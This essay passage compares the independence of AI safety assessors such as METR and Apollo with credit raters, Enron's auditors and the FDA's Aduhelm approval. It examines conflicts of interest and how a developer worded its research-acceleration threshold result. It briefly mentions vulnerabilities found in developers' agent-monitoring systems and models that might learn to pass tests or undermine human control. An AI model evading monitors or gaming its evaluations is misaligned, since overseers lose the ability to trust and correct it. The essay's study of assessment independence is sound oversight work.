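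These results are compatible with Xia's. Egan-Jones may have improved S&P's work without being a better rater than S&P, because S&P now faced a second opinion that the issuer had not chosen and could not dismiss.

Assessors can also have interests other than fees. Two investment firms, Berkshire Hathaway and Davis Selected Advisors, together owned about 23.5 percent of Moody's from 2001 to 2010. *Does it matter who owns Moody's?* (Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou, 2015) found that Moody's graded important companies in these two shareholders' portfolios more favourably than S&P did, and that the difference grew with the size and length of the holding. Individual analysts also have careers to consider. *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) studied analysts who left a rating agency to work for a company they had rated. Before the move, their grades for the future employer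 were inflated compared with other agencies' grades, but their grades for the other companies they covered were not. The prospect of the job therefore explains the inflation better than general leniency does. Under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, an American agency must review the grades an analyst worked on in the year before such a move.

### Who chooses and pays in AI testing

The developer of an unreleased AI model can prevent an assessment by withholding the model, which makes the model more like a CDO than a corporate bond. The developer also usually chooses the assessor. It chooses before the results exist, so it can't simply pick the assessor that gives the lowest risk score, but it can avoid assessors who were strict in the past. It may also have some choice over which results to publish. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it reports outside assessors' findings in its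 system cards "where possible and relevant". This may only mean that it leaves out trivial or sensitive results. But readers of a system card can't tell how many assessments are missing, just as investors can't tell how many ratings an issuer discarded.

Assessors also tend to specialise, for example in hacking, deception or long autonomous tasks. Few of them address the same question, which limits developers' ability to shop for a favourable answer. It also means that assessors seldom get a second opinion on their results, though second opinions seem to have improved S&P's ratings.

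Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot in which Transluce staff need OpenAI's approval to take part. OpenAI can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. A company has good reason to check who will read its internal records, and nobody has reported OpenAI rejecting a person for being too critical. But Michalek's experience at Moody's illustrates how a veto over staff could be used. It is also odd for the company being assessed to judge whether its assessors have conflicts of interest. Transluce has promised to publish any requests for further access that OpenAI declines, but it makes no similar promise about staff OpenAI rejects.

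Assessors differ in what funding they accept. Transluce and its staff accept no payment for the pilot, but OpenAI covers the cost of compute (the processing power needed to run the models) and provides devices and desks. METR supplements its donations with a small contract with the European AI Office. It refuses gifts from employees of the most advanced AI companies, and gifts made at their direction. It uses the free tokens it gets from developers for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations, so a developer that withdrew them in a dispute over one evaluation would also raise the cost of METR's other work.

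In *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo Research asks developers to pay a fair market price for its work because it believes a healthy evaluation industry should resemble larger, established ones. It turns down work if the payment depends on the outcome. It also refuses separate grants or investments from companies it evaluates or expects to evaluate, and it keeps anyone with a financial interest in a company off that company's evaluation.

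The ban on payment by result is worth having, but it deals with a fairly crude risk. A fixed fee for each job doesn't protect an assessor that is worried about losing the next one. A rating agency's fee schedule didn't depend on the grade either, but an unhappy bank could take that deal and the next one to another agency. Apollo works repeatedly for the same developer. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists its system-card assessments, including one of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol dated July 2026.

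FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, limits this exposure by capping revenue from for-profit AI developers at 10 percent of its total, a policy set out in *We are committed to transparency*. It could therefore lose all of that revenue without closing. FAR.AI also keeps the right to publish insights that reveal nothing confidential, and says it has turned down contracts that restricted its rights. Those refusals are more convincing than a promise alone because they meant giving up income.

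### Jobs, prestige and ownership

AI assessors and developers recruit from the same small group of researchers. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) notes that in autumn 2025 it hired the economist Tom Cunningham, most recently a data scientist at OpenAI. Hiring from a developer can bring useful inside knowledge, but also old friendships and perhaps shares in the former employer. The study of credit analysts suggests that moves from assessor to developer are the greater worry, since an assessor's staff may go easy on a company they hope to join.

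Evaluators can pay their staff well to make jobs at developers less tempting. METR's *Careers* page advertises base salaries competitive with those at top AI labs. That removes part of the temptation, but base salaries exclude company shares, which can be worth far more at a fast-growing developer. Apollo's rule on financial interests would cover a researcher who owns shares in a developer, but it is less clear that it covers one who hopes for a job offer. None of Apollo's four published rules sets a cooling-off period, a minimum wait before researchers join a company they have assessed. METR has a separate conflict-of-interest policy, under which it tries to reduce conflicts and discloses any remaining ones in its reports. Disclosure works for known conflicts, but a researcher can easily leave out a private hope of working for a developer.

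Access also brings prestige, which can help an assessor raise money. METR's *Why donate?* page lists three achievements that donors have made possible. One is the *Frontier Risk Report*, which METR could not have produced in that form without the cooperation of four developers. The other two, a study of how the length of tasks AI can complete has grown and a trial of AI's effect on programmers' speed, depended much less on developers' goodwill. If developers denied METR access, it would still have work to show donors, but its appeal for funds would be weaker.

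A developer could also buy an assessor outright. This is more plausible if the assessor is a company rather than a nonprofit, and Apollo announced in January 2026 that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public mission. Apollo's rules bar investment from the developers it evaluates, which prevents them from gradually buying their way to ownership, but the rules don't mention a sale of the whole company. There is no sign that Apollo plans to sell. Even without such plans, an assessor's owners might prefer to stay on good terms with the most likely buyers.

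### Does refusing fees remove the dependence?

Refusing fees from developers makes an assessor less dependent on them. METR's donors fund it regardless of what its tests find. Late in 2025 METR was looking for around $5 million for each of its three main lines of work. By August 2026 it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, according to METR's *Updates*. An assessor with that much money doesn't have to lay off staff because one developer is angry, and it could pay for its own tokens if it had to.

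METR cannot buy an unreleased model, a model's raw reasoning or a company's internal records on the open market. Only the developer can provide this material, and METR now regularly relies on it. Between October 2025 and early November 2026, METR published seven assessments of Anthropic's models, risk reports or monitoring systems.

The best evidence that this matters comes from the *Frontier Risk Report*. The need for good relations with the companies led METR to hold back some criticisms, affected how it designed the exercise, and led it to set a relatively high bar for contesting the companies' redactions. METR also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety. There may be good scientific reasons to avoid such comparisons in a first pilot, but they are also what a customer or a regulator would most like to have.

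METR depends on AI companies for access but has still published unfavorable results about them. In March 2026 it reported that one of its researchers had found several new vulnerabilities in the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and in October it reported new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's. A company may welcome such findings because it can fix the flaws and cite the exercise as proof of diligence. A conclusion that a model was too dangerous to release would strain the relationship much more.

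An assessor that refuses fees therefore still depends on the developer, mostly for access, which is harder to get from other sources. FAR.AI can cap its income from developers at 10 percent and raise the rest elsewhere, but only OpenAI can give an assessor access to OpenAI's unreleased models. Donors could fully replace the free compute, and assessors could adopt cooling-off periods without anyone's permission. To remove the remaining dependence, someone other than the developer would have to decide which assessors get access.

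## Deciding which findings are serious enough to report

An assessor that is willing to stand firm still has to decide which findings are worth arguing over. Few accounts are free of errors, and an auditor who insisted that the client fix every one would never finish. Auditors therefore judge whether each error is material, meaning large enough to matter to someone reading the accounts. This is sensible, but it gives the two sides something to bargain over, because the client can refuse any correction that the auditor is willing to call immaterial.

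### How an auditor waives a correction

Before a financial audit begins, the auditor sets a materiality figure, often around 5 percent of the company's pre-tax profit. The auditor lists the errors it finds, except the clearly trivial ones, and proposes a correction for each. The company's managers decide which corrections to record, since the accounts are theirs. The auditor then adds up the errors left uncorrected. If the total is material, the auditor must press for more corrections or warn readers that the accounts are wrong. If it isn't, the auditor may waive the remaining corrections and sign.

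Suppose a company reports a pre-tax profit of $200 million and the auditor sets materiality at $10 million. The auditor finds that the company has overvalued its inventory by $9 million and recorded $4 million of sales too early. Together these errors are material, so the managers have to correct at least one of them. If they correct the inventory, the auditor can waive the $4 million sales error. If they correct only the sales, the auditor can waive the inventory error, and the published profit is still $9 million too high. Investors see the same clean opinion either way and never see which errors the auditor waived.

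A waiver isn't necessarily a concession, because many items on an auditor's list are differences over estimates, such as how many customers will fail to pay, and the managers' estimate may be as good as the auditor's.

### Enron's 1997 accounts

Enron reported a net profit of $105 million for 1997. Arthur Andersen had proposed corrections that would have lowered it by $51 million, or almost half. Enron declined to record them, and Andersen signed the accounts anyway.

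Joseph Berardino, Andersen's chief executive, defended this decision before a committee of the US House of Representatives in December 2001. He said that Enron had earned $584 million in 1996 but took unusually large one-off charges in 1997, so the auditors had compared the corrections with "normalized" income, which leaves out unusual items. The corrections came to less than 8 percent of normalized income. This implies that normalized income was about $640 million or more, roughly six times the profit Enron actually reported.

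Normalizing has a legitimate purpose. If a company breaks even, 5 percent of its profit is zero, so any error would count as material. But investors who read the 1997 accounts saw a profit of $105 million, and many would have wanted to know that the auditors' own corrections would have reduced it to $54 million. Brody, Lowe and Pany (2003) raised this objection in the title of their paper, *Could $51 Million Be Immaterial When Enron Reports Income of $105 Million?* Even on Andersen's measure, the corrections seem to have exceeded the customary 5 percent. Auditors generally treated anything between 5 and 10 percent as a matter of judgement, and Andersen made this judgement knowing that Enron had already refused to make the corrections.

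In November 2001 Enron restated its accounts for 1997 to 2000, and the new figures for 1997 included the $51 million. It filed for bankruptcy less than four weeks later. Most of the restatement concerned partnerships that Enron had wrongly kept off its books, so the waived corrections did not cause the bankruptcy. It is also unclear from Berardino's testimony whether the auditors chose normalized income because they thought it was the right measure or because it allowed them to sign. Only the second reason would make it softening, and the accounts would look the same either way.

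### What the SEC changed in 1999

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had tried to make such waivers harder before Enron collapsed. Its chairman, Arthur Levitt, complained in 1998 that some companies deliberately recorded errors just under a percentage limit and then defended them as immaterial. In August 1999 the commission's staff published Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99 (SAB 99), which advised companies and auditors on how to judge materiality.

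The staff accepted 5 percent as a starting point but not as a sufficient test. A smaller error can still be material if it turns a loss into a profit, hides a failure to meet analysts' forecasts, keeps the company within the terms of a loan or raises the managers' bonuses. For example, if analysts expect $1.00 a share and a company that earned 99 cents reports $1.00, the error is only about 1 percent of profit. But it determines whether the company appears to have met the forecast, which may be what investors care about most. The staff also told auditors to consider each error separately before offsetting one against another, and warned that a deliberate error could break the law even if it was small.

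An auditing standard issued later the same year required managers to state in writing that they believed the uncorrected errors were immaterial. It also required auditors to tell the audit committee, the group of directors who oversee the audit, about the errors. Directors outside the negotiation between managers and auditors now saw the list, but investors still didn't.

SAB 99 kept the existing legal definition, under which a fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important, and did not set a new percentage. This made relying on 5 percent alone much harder to defend, but auditor and client could still argue about what a reasonable investor would think.

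### What auditors concede and what they get for it

Such arguments are routine in financial auditing. *Evidence About Auditor–Client Management Negotiation Concerning Client's Financial Reporting* (Gibbins, Salterio and Webb, 2001) surveyed 93 experienced audit partners in Canada and found that about two-thirds of them negotiated with at least half of their clients. That figure does not show who usually wins.

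Nelson, Elliott and Tarpley (2002) addressed that question more directly in *Evidence from Auditors about Managers' and Auditors' Earnings Management Decisions*. They asked 253 auditors at one of the largest firms to recall cases where they believed a client was trying to manipulate its reported profit, and collected 515 attempts. Auditors were more likely to demand a correction if the attempt raised the current year's profit, if they considered the amount material, or if the client was small. The last result seems to conflict with Reynolds and Francis's finding that auditors were stricter with their larger clients. But Reynolds and Francis studied warnings of imminent failure, where an auditor's mistake soon comes to light, while many of the attempts in the survey concerned judgements that nobody outside the audit would revisit.

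Whether auditors objected also depended on the type of rule. American accounting rules at the time required a company to put a lease on its balance sheet if it ran for at least 75 percent of the asset's life, so a company could sign a lease for 74 percent. Auditors were less likely to object when a client had arranged a transaction to fall on the right side of a precise rule like this. They were also less likely to object when the rule was vague and the client simply argued for a convenient estimate. A precise rule is therefore not a complete defence, because clients can arrange transactions to fall just outside its limits. These findings rely on auditors' own recollections, which leave out attempts they failed to notice and probably favour the ones they remember handling well.

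Waiving minor corrections can help an auditor persuade a client to accept significant ones. In *The Effect of Auditors' Use of a Reciprocity-Based Strategy on Auditor-Client Negotiations*, Sanchez, Agoglia and Hatfield (2007) ran an experiment in which financial managers played the client. Some learned that the auditor had found several minor errors and was willing to waive them, while others heard only about the significant corrections. Those who knew about the concessions were more willing to record the significant corrections, which reduced the company's profit, and were more satisfied with the auditor. If real clients behave the same way, this bargaining improves the accounts, because the auditor secures significant corrections by giving up trivial ones. However, the method works only if the waived items really are trivial, and an auditor could abuse it by padding the list with such items.

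Better evidence that the process improves accounts comes from China, where researchers obtained companies' profit figures from before and after the audit. *The effect of audit adjustments on earnings quality* (Lennox, Wu and Zhang, 2016) found that the auditors' changes made reported profits a better guide to the companies' performance, even though the final figures were negotiated.

Choudhary, Merkley and Schipper (2019), in *Auditors' Quantitative Materiality Judgments*, studied the materiality thresholds that auditors actually used, which the US audit regulator collects when it inspects their work. Auditors did not apply the 5 percent rule mechanically, and some chose thresholds that were loose by the usual standards for a company of that kind. Looser thresholds were associated with fewer hours of work, smaller proposed corrections and more restatements in later years. This is a correlation,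 and auditors may differ in other ways. But a loose threshold can plausibly do harm in two ways, because the auditor searches less thoroughly and can then waive more of what it finds.

### Thresholds made of words

AI testing has no counterpart to the 5 percent rule for materiality in audits. A finding usually becomes serious when it puts a model over one of the developer's thresholds, or close to one. Developers define many thresholds loosely, so which findings count as serious depends on how the thresholds are worded. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" in its August 2026 risk report, citing recent cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic published this unwelcome change, but nobody has said how much risk separates the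 two labels, so an assessor who thought Anthropic had picked the wrong one would struggle to prove it.

Anthropic's threshold for the automation of AI research is more definite. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that there are two ways to meet it. The first is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is a doubling of the pace at which Anthropic's models improve, so that one year brings as much progress as two years did before. For the doubling to count, it must be plausible that automated research accounts for a substantial part of it, and likely that the trend would lead to still greater acceleration. Anthropic can declare the threshold met if it either observes or expects the doubling.

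Whether progress has sped up by a factor of 2 depends on the baseline, so an outsider can't check it from that number alone. Suppose a developer's models used to improve by 10 points a year on average, and by 12 in their fastest period. If they now improve by 21 points a year, the pace is 2.1 times the average but only 1.75 times the fastest. Anthropic's policy specifies comparisons with both the pace the company would have expected without significant help from AI and the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help. Andersen's choice of normalized income had a similar effect, but Anthropic wrote its comparisons into the policy beforehand. Anthropic can still revise the policy, and its *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated version of this threshold among the changes since the previous report.

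METR's review of that previous report, from February 2026, resembles an auditor's list of proposed corrections. Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker Anthropic models posed a very low risk of causing catastrophe by automating research. Part of the evidence was a survey of staff who used the model. METR objected that the survey was too small, its questions were too coarse, and people are bad at answering such questions accurately. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". An auditor might have waived that error as trivial, but a single answer carries more weight in a small survey, and METR listed it as a significant issue.

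METR agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests. It would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. The updated version of METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* anticipated Anthropic's corrections but still found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR could publish both objections, whereas an auditor who accepts a company's profit figure but objects to the evidence for it would normally tell only the company.

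METR also pointed out that AI could greatly speed up research long before automating all of it. Anthropic's February argument had missed this possibility, which had become the central question by August.

### "Less than a factor of 2"

In its August report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2", and concluded that it had not crossed the threshold. SiliconANGLE quoted the company as saying "we are less confident in this assessment" than before.

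Anthropic also wrote a private version of the report, which METR read. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says this version put the central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR used the private figures to calculate that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. It thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

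METR published its verdict on November 5 in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed with Anthropic that the models available on July 15, the date the report covered, posed a low risk of catastrophe, but it thought it plausible that they had crossed the threshold by then. Zinner adds that METR thought the public text understated the acceleration, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the threshold by July 15.

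The gap between 1.97 and 2 is 1.5 percent, which would be immaterial under any rule of thumb, but it matters a great deal under the reasoning of SAB 99 because it decides which side of the threshold the result falls on. The gap is also far smaller than the uncertainty in such estimates. When METR later used a composite of benchmark scores to measure how fast Anthropic's models were improving, its main estimate was 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa reports that different assumptions about task difficulty produced estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. A reader told only that the factor is "less than 2" can't know that the evidence barely shows which side of the threshold it falls on.

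The wording of a result can change a reader's impression without changing the facts. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 or more. "At least 1.5", "less than 2" and "roughly 2" would all be true of a result of 1.97, but the first two sound much more reassuring than the third.

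Anthropic can reasonably defend the sentence it published, which was accurate judging by the known figures. Its best estimate was below 2, it suspected that even this was too high, and it told the public that its confidence had fallen. But it left out the private report's acknowledgement that the true figure might well exceed 2, which bears directly on whether Anthropic had crossed its own threshold. The public record doesn't show why, and a company may have commercial reasons to be vague about its rate of progress as well as reasons to look safe.

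The episode is evidence that a developer used favourable wording and that an assessor publicly disagreed, not that the assessor softened its finding. METR contradicted Anthropic on the most sensitive point in the section, even though it depended on Anthropic for all of the private evidence. METR's word "plausible" was cautious, but that caution matches an indicator of 1.97 and a team that mostly leaned the other way.

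Andersen and Enron also disagreed about a number, but investors learned of it only after Enron had restated its accounts. METR's disagreement became public within about three months of the risk report. The terms of the review helped, because Anthropic could redact non-public information but METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing material. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed another part of the same report, and METR had less protection there because Anthropic could veto the whole review. Anthropic redacted nothing, and its comments led to minor changes in wording and method that did not change the conclusions.

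In financial auditing, a company's audit committee hears about uncorrected errors before the accounts are published. The closest equivalent at Anthropic is its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body that helps choose the company's directors. The trust can request an external review of a risk report, but Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* in August that it had not done so in this case. METR reviewed the report under a separate arrangement with the company, but its review appeared long after the report, so for most of the autumn readers had only Anthropic's wording.

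### Anthropic says it has met the threshold

Anthropic was meanwhile preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had to describe its risks to investors in SEC filings. In the first version, filed on October 26, it warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On November 2, Anthropic added that this had happened before, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10, five days after METR's review, it announced that it had met the threshold.

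Anthropic's grounds were "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", rather than what it had observed in current models. The policy allows this, and Zinner gives a good reason for it. Benchmark scores lag behind the research that produced them, so a company that waited for the scores would make its safety decisions too late. One day earlier, Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 had said that the company did not think that model met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the system card concerns a single model, while the later statement concerns the direction of the company's research.

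The announcement doesn't prove that the August wording was wrong, because Anthropic based the announcement on expectations in November, while METR's objection concerned models that existed in July. The timing also doesn't show that METR's review prompted the announcement, since Anthropic had already told investors on November 2 that the threshold might be close. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. Legal risk may have mattered too. Investors can sue over a material misstatement or omission in such a filing, which gives a company's lawyers a strong reason to prefer the less reassuring wording.

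A determination based on expectations is even harder for outsiders to check than one based on results. Anthropic did not specify which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a companion to the review, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Outsiders might also want to verify what Anthropic does after meeting the threshold, since its policy then calls for closer recording of critical AI development, more thorough tests of its models' aims and ambitious security research. The company told investors it was still evaluating the implications.

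Informed readers of the same public evidence can reach firmer conclusions than METR did. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but had no part in this project and did not see the unredacted report. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) compared the published findings with Anthropic's policy and judged that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already. That was in November, so it doesn't contradict the researchers who leaned the other way about July. But she and Anthropic, writing within days of each other, disagreed about whether the progress already observed was enough, and the policy contains no agreed method for settling this.

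### Auditing without accounting standards

Cotra (2026) argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of "auditing" AI companies was premature, because auditors have settled standards and AI companies share none for the risk of losing control of a model. Nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model would try to undermine human control, and a model that scores well on a developer's tests may only have learned to pass them. Companies' claims about safety are also mostly too vague to verify or disprove.

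Cotra concluded that assessors should spend less effort checking companies' claims and more on producing their own evidence, which they should publish as fully as they can. Outside scientists could then judge both the evidence and the assessor, which would make it harder for a developer to benefit from hiring a friendly one. She admits that full openness is impossible. For example, when METR investigated a security incident involving OpenAI and the software platform Hugging Face, it described its methods but didn't publish its prompts or code.

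The August report partly supports her view. METR and Anthropic had the same private figures and largely agreed about them, yet they could not say whether a threshold that Anthropic itself had written had been met in July. But even an imperfect number helps an assessor hold a developer to its claims. The claim of "less than a factor of 2" was precise enough for METR to compare it with the figures and object, which it could not have done with "low".

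Publishing the evidence could also be risky. McCandlish defended the redactions partly by arguing that the details could show other developers how to make faster progress. That argument has some merit if faster progress is itself the danger, but it is also convenient for a company with competitors. METR recorded the argument without endorsing it, and wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal."

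Some improvements are possible before the science is settled. A developer and an assessor could agree in advance which indicator to use, which past period to compare it with, and how to describe a result too close to the threshold to call. Neither side could then pick a convenient benchmark after seeing the results, as critics suspect Andersen did. The lease rule shows the limit of this approach. A developer that knows the exact threshold can arrange its measurements to stay just below it, and the assessor would need to be free to report that too.

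## Working together before a decision, and against a deadline

An assessor and a developer have to start working together early if they want to agree on a measure before the results are in. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) routinely works this way with the companies whose drugs it judges, often for years before a decision. This contact can improve trials, but it can also lead officials to side with the company.

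### How a drug reaches a decision

A company usually meets FDA officials before it first gives a drug to people, and again before Phase 3, the large and expensive trials that test whether the drug works. At the second meeting they discuss which patients to enrol, what dose to give and how to measure success. After the trials the company submits an application, and FDA doctors, statisticians and other specialists review it and send questions. In difficult cases the FDA also consults an advisory committee of outside experts, whose recommendation it generally follows but can reject. Near the end, the two sides negotiate the label, the official description of who should take the drug and what the risks are. The FDA aims to finish its review by a target date.

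Most of this contact is useful. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) reports that about 90 percent of the drugs that enter human trials never win approval. Better planning could prevent some of those failures. Suppose a company plans to test a dementia drug on 1,500 patients and to count a better score on a memory quiz as success. If the FDA would not accept the quiz as proof that patients are better off, the company should hear this before the trial begins. Otherwise it wastes years, and patients take the risks of a trial that can't answer the question. Advice at this stage doesn't soften a finding, because the trial hasn't produced any results. The danger that officials will soften a finding grows when they start helping the company analyse results they will later judge.

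### Aducanumab

Biogen tested the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab, later sold as Aduhelm, in two identically designed Phase 3 trials, Study 301 and Study 302. The drug clears amyloid plaques, clumps of protein that build up in patients' brains. In March 2019 Biogen stopped both trials because an interim analysis of about half the patients suggested that neither would succeed. But researchers had kept collecting data in the meantime, and in the fuller results from Study 302, patients on the high dose declined 0.39 points less on an 18-point scale than those on a placebo. In Study 301, the high-dose patients did slightly worse than the placebo group.

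The fullest account of what happened next is *The High Price of Aduhelm’s Approval* (2022), a report by the House Oversight and Energy and Commerce Committees, whose staff reviewed more than 500,000 pages of documents. In May 2019 Billy Dunn, the FDA's leading neurology official, discussed the data with Biogen's head of research at a conference and suggested a formal meeting. At that meeting, in June, the FDA and Biogen agreed to re-examine the trials in a joint working group. Over the next year they had at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges, including more than 40 meetings of the working group. The FDA had no official record of at least 66 calls and email exchanges, and one of its reviewers said that Biogen kept the minutes of the working group's meetings.

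*Aduhelm Investigation* (2022), the House Oversight and Energy and Commerce Committees' collection of underlying documents, includes the minutes of the first meeting, in July 2019. The group's leaders planned to speak twice a week. Their first task was to "virtually complete" the trials by using statistical models to estimate how they would have ended. The minutes place emphasis on scientific rigour, but also include a statement that the team "should feel proud to be driving this endeavor forward."

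FDA statisticians attended that first meeting. In September 2019 one of them concluded that the data did not provide substantial evidence of effectiveness, the legal standard for approval. After the statisticians raised their concerns, the working group stopped inviting them.

The FDA and the company normally write separate briefings for an advisory committee. For aducanumab, the FDA and Biogen wrote one together, which the FDA had done only nine times before, always for cancer drugs. Biogen could therefore see the FDA's responses in advance. FDA staff once asked Biogen to move a paragraph the FDA had drafted for its own section into Biogen's. The FDA's statisticians learned of the document only when they received a draft, two or three days before their comments were due. An internal FDA review later found that the document leaned towards approval and did not give the statisticians' view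 equal weight. It concluded that a joint document was the wrong choice when the agency's own experts disagreed so much.

The committee met in November 2020. *Adcomm gives big thumbs down to aducanumab* (Oakes, 2020) reported that some members found it hard to tell the FDA's view from Biogen's. The document still did not persuade the committee. Ten members voted that Study 302 could not serve as the primary evidence that the drug worked, and the eleventh was uncertain.

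The statisticians repeated their objections to an internal FDA council in the spring of 2021. Under the plan for Study 302, researchers should have stopped testing for further effects once the low dose had failed. The statisticians also found little or no correlation between how much plaque a patient lost and how well the patient did. The FDA's clinical pharmacologists replied that the link was strong when groups of patients were compared, and that comparing individuals can hide a real effect. They also had supporting data from similar drugs. The statisticians did not have the stronger argument on every point.

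For nine months the FDA had considered ordinary approval, which requires evidence that patients benefit. After the council responded unfavourably on April 7, the FDA turned to accelerated approval, which requires only an effect on a laboratory measure that is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit, with another trial to follow. The FDA used amyloid plaque as the measure, although Dunn had told the advisory committee in November that the agency was not using amyloid in that way. The FDA's *Draft Questions* (2020) had asked the committee whether the drug affected the biology of the disease, but nobody had asked it to vote on accelerated approval, and the FDA did not consult it again.

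Senior officials met on April 26, and most supported the new route. Sylva Collins, the head of biostatistics, argued that the evidence was too weak for any kind of approval, according to Fierce Biotech's *New FDA papers reveal internal split over Biogen's Aduhelm approval*. The FDA approved the drug on June 7, three months after the original target date reported in NeurologyLive's *Aducanumab Approval Not Recommended by FDA Advisory Committee*.

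The FDA's leaders had a serious defence. In *Accelerated Approval of Aducanumab NDA for Alzheimer’s disease*, a memo to the committee's chair, Dunn (2021) wrote that officials had considered the accelerated route because the trials conflicted. That route exists for serious diseases where the final benefit is still uncertain. Peter Stein, who ran the Office of New Drugs, conceded in a memo quoted by BioPharma Dive that the clinical evidence fell short of the ordinary standard, but stressed that patients were dying and desperate for treatment. Another trial could have taken years. Janet Woodcock, the acting head of the FDA, called the evidence "very, very solid" and attributed the controversy to "process problems", according to Citeline's *Woodcock Attributes Aduhelm Approval Controversy To ‘Process Problems’*. In September 2022 Biogen and its partner Eisai announced that a similar drug, lecanemab,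 had slowed patients' decline in a trial of 1,795 people. That result supports the theory that removing amyloid can help, but it doesn't show that aducanumab helps.

During talks about the drug's label, the FDA encouraged Biogen to seek approval for everyone with Alzheimer's, although the trials had enrolled only people in the early stages of the disease. Some Biogen managers worried that the company would lose credibility, but an internal document read "NO plan to push back". A month after the approval, following criticism from doctors, Biogen asked the FDA to narrow the label.

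Three committee members resigned in protest. Medicare agreed to cover the drug only for patients in approved studies. Biogen had hoped for peak sales of $18 billion a year, but in 2021 the drug brought in $3 million. In January 2024 the company announced it would stop selling Aduhelm and end the follow-up trial meant to confirm the drug's benefit. It said it was moving resources to other Alzheimer's drugs and that safety and effectiveness had played no part in the decision.

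The congressional report describes no threat by Biogen and no trade for the approval. The case looks more like bias, since officials spent a year helping to build an argument and then judged it, while colleagues who doubted it no longer attended the meetings. The FDA's internal reviewers, however, thought the contact went beyond the norm but was appropriate for a disease with so few treatments. The missing records make the disagreement hard to settle, because outsiders can't tell which analyses were Biogen's idea and which were the FDA's. The House Oversight and Energy and Commerce Committees recommended that the FDA document every substantive contact with a company. The agency has since become more open about its refusals, at least. In July 2025 it published more than 200 past letters declining to approve a drug.

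### Approvals just before a deadline

Congress introduced the FDA's review deadlines in 1992, in a law that also let the agency charge drug companies fees. The deadline is now six months for the most urgently needed drugs and ten months for most others. No law compels the FDA to meet it, but Congress considers the agency's record when it renews the fees, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. In 2008 those fees covered about half of the $680 million the FDA spent reviewing new drugs.

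In the *New England Journal of Medicine* that year, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn examined 313 drugs that the FDA had approved between 1993 and 2004, 97 of them within two months of the deadline. Fourteen percent of those 97 drugs later had severe safety problems, compared with 3 percent of the others. A problem counted as severe if the drug left the market or received a "black box" warning, the strongest kind.

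The FDA pointed out mistakes in Carpenter's data. He admitted missing four or five black box warnings, said that the FDA had missed many as well, and released his raw data. In the corrected figures, reported in KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, 15 percent of 88 drugs approved near the deadline had problems, compared with 5 percent of 226 others. The correction narrowed the gap from more than fourfold to threefold. Only about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second had problems, so misclassifying a handful makes a large difference.

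A longer study, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012), again found that approvals pile up before deadlines and that those drugs have more safety problems. It suggests that officials cut short the last stage of the work, when they deliberate over the evidence and write the label. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli replied in *Time Enough for Safety* that the study contained clear errors and left out other likely causes. After correcting the errors and accounting for those causes, they found that the link to safety was neither robust nor statistically significant. Nardinelli, the FDA economist who had challenged the first study, wasn't neutral, but a result that depends so much on how researchers clean the data is not secure.

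Cohen, Gurun and Li looked instead at deadlines that no rule imposes. About 15 percent of American drug approvals came in December, compared with the 8 percent expected if approvals were spread evenly over the year. Approvals also surged at the ends of months and before Thanksgiving. Drugs approved at these times had more reports of serious side effects, even after the researchers allowed for the disease and the size of the market. They found no sign that the drugs were more complex or that companies had timed their applications for busy periods. They suggest that officials hurry to finish pending work before these dates, and that they lean towards approval because the number of approvals is visible at once while the harm may take years to appear. But if the FDA is generally too cautious, a hurried approval could still do more good than harm, and the researchers could not measure the benefits.

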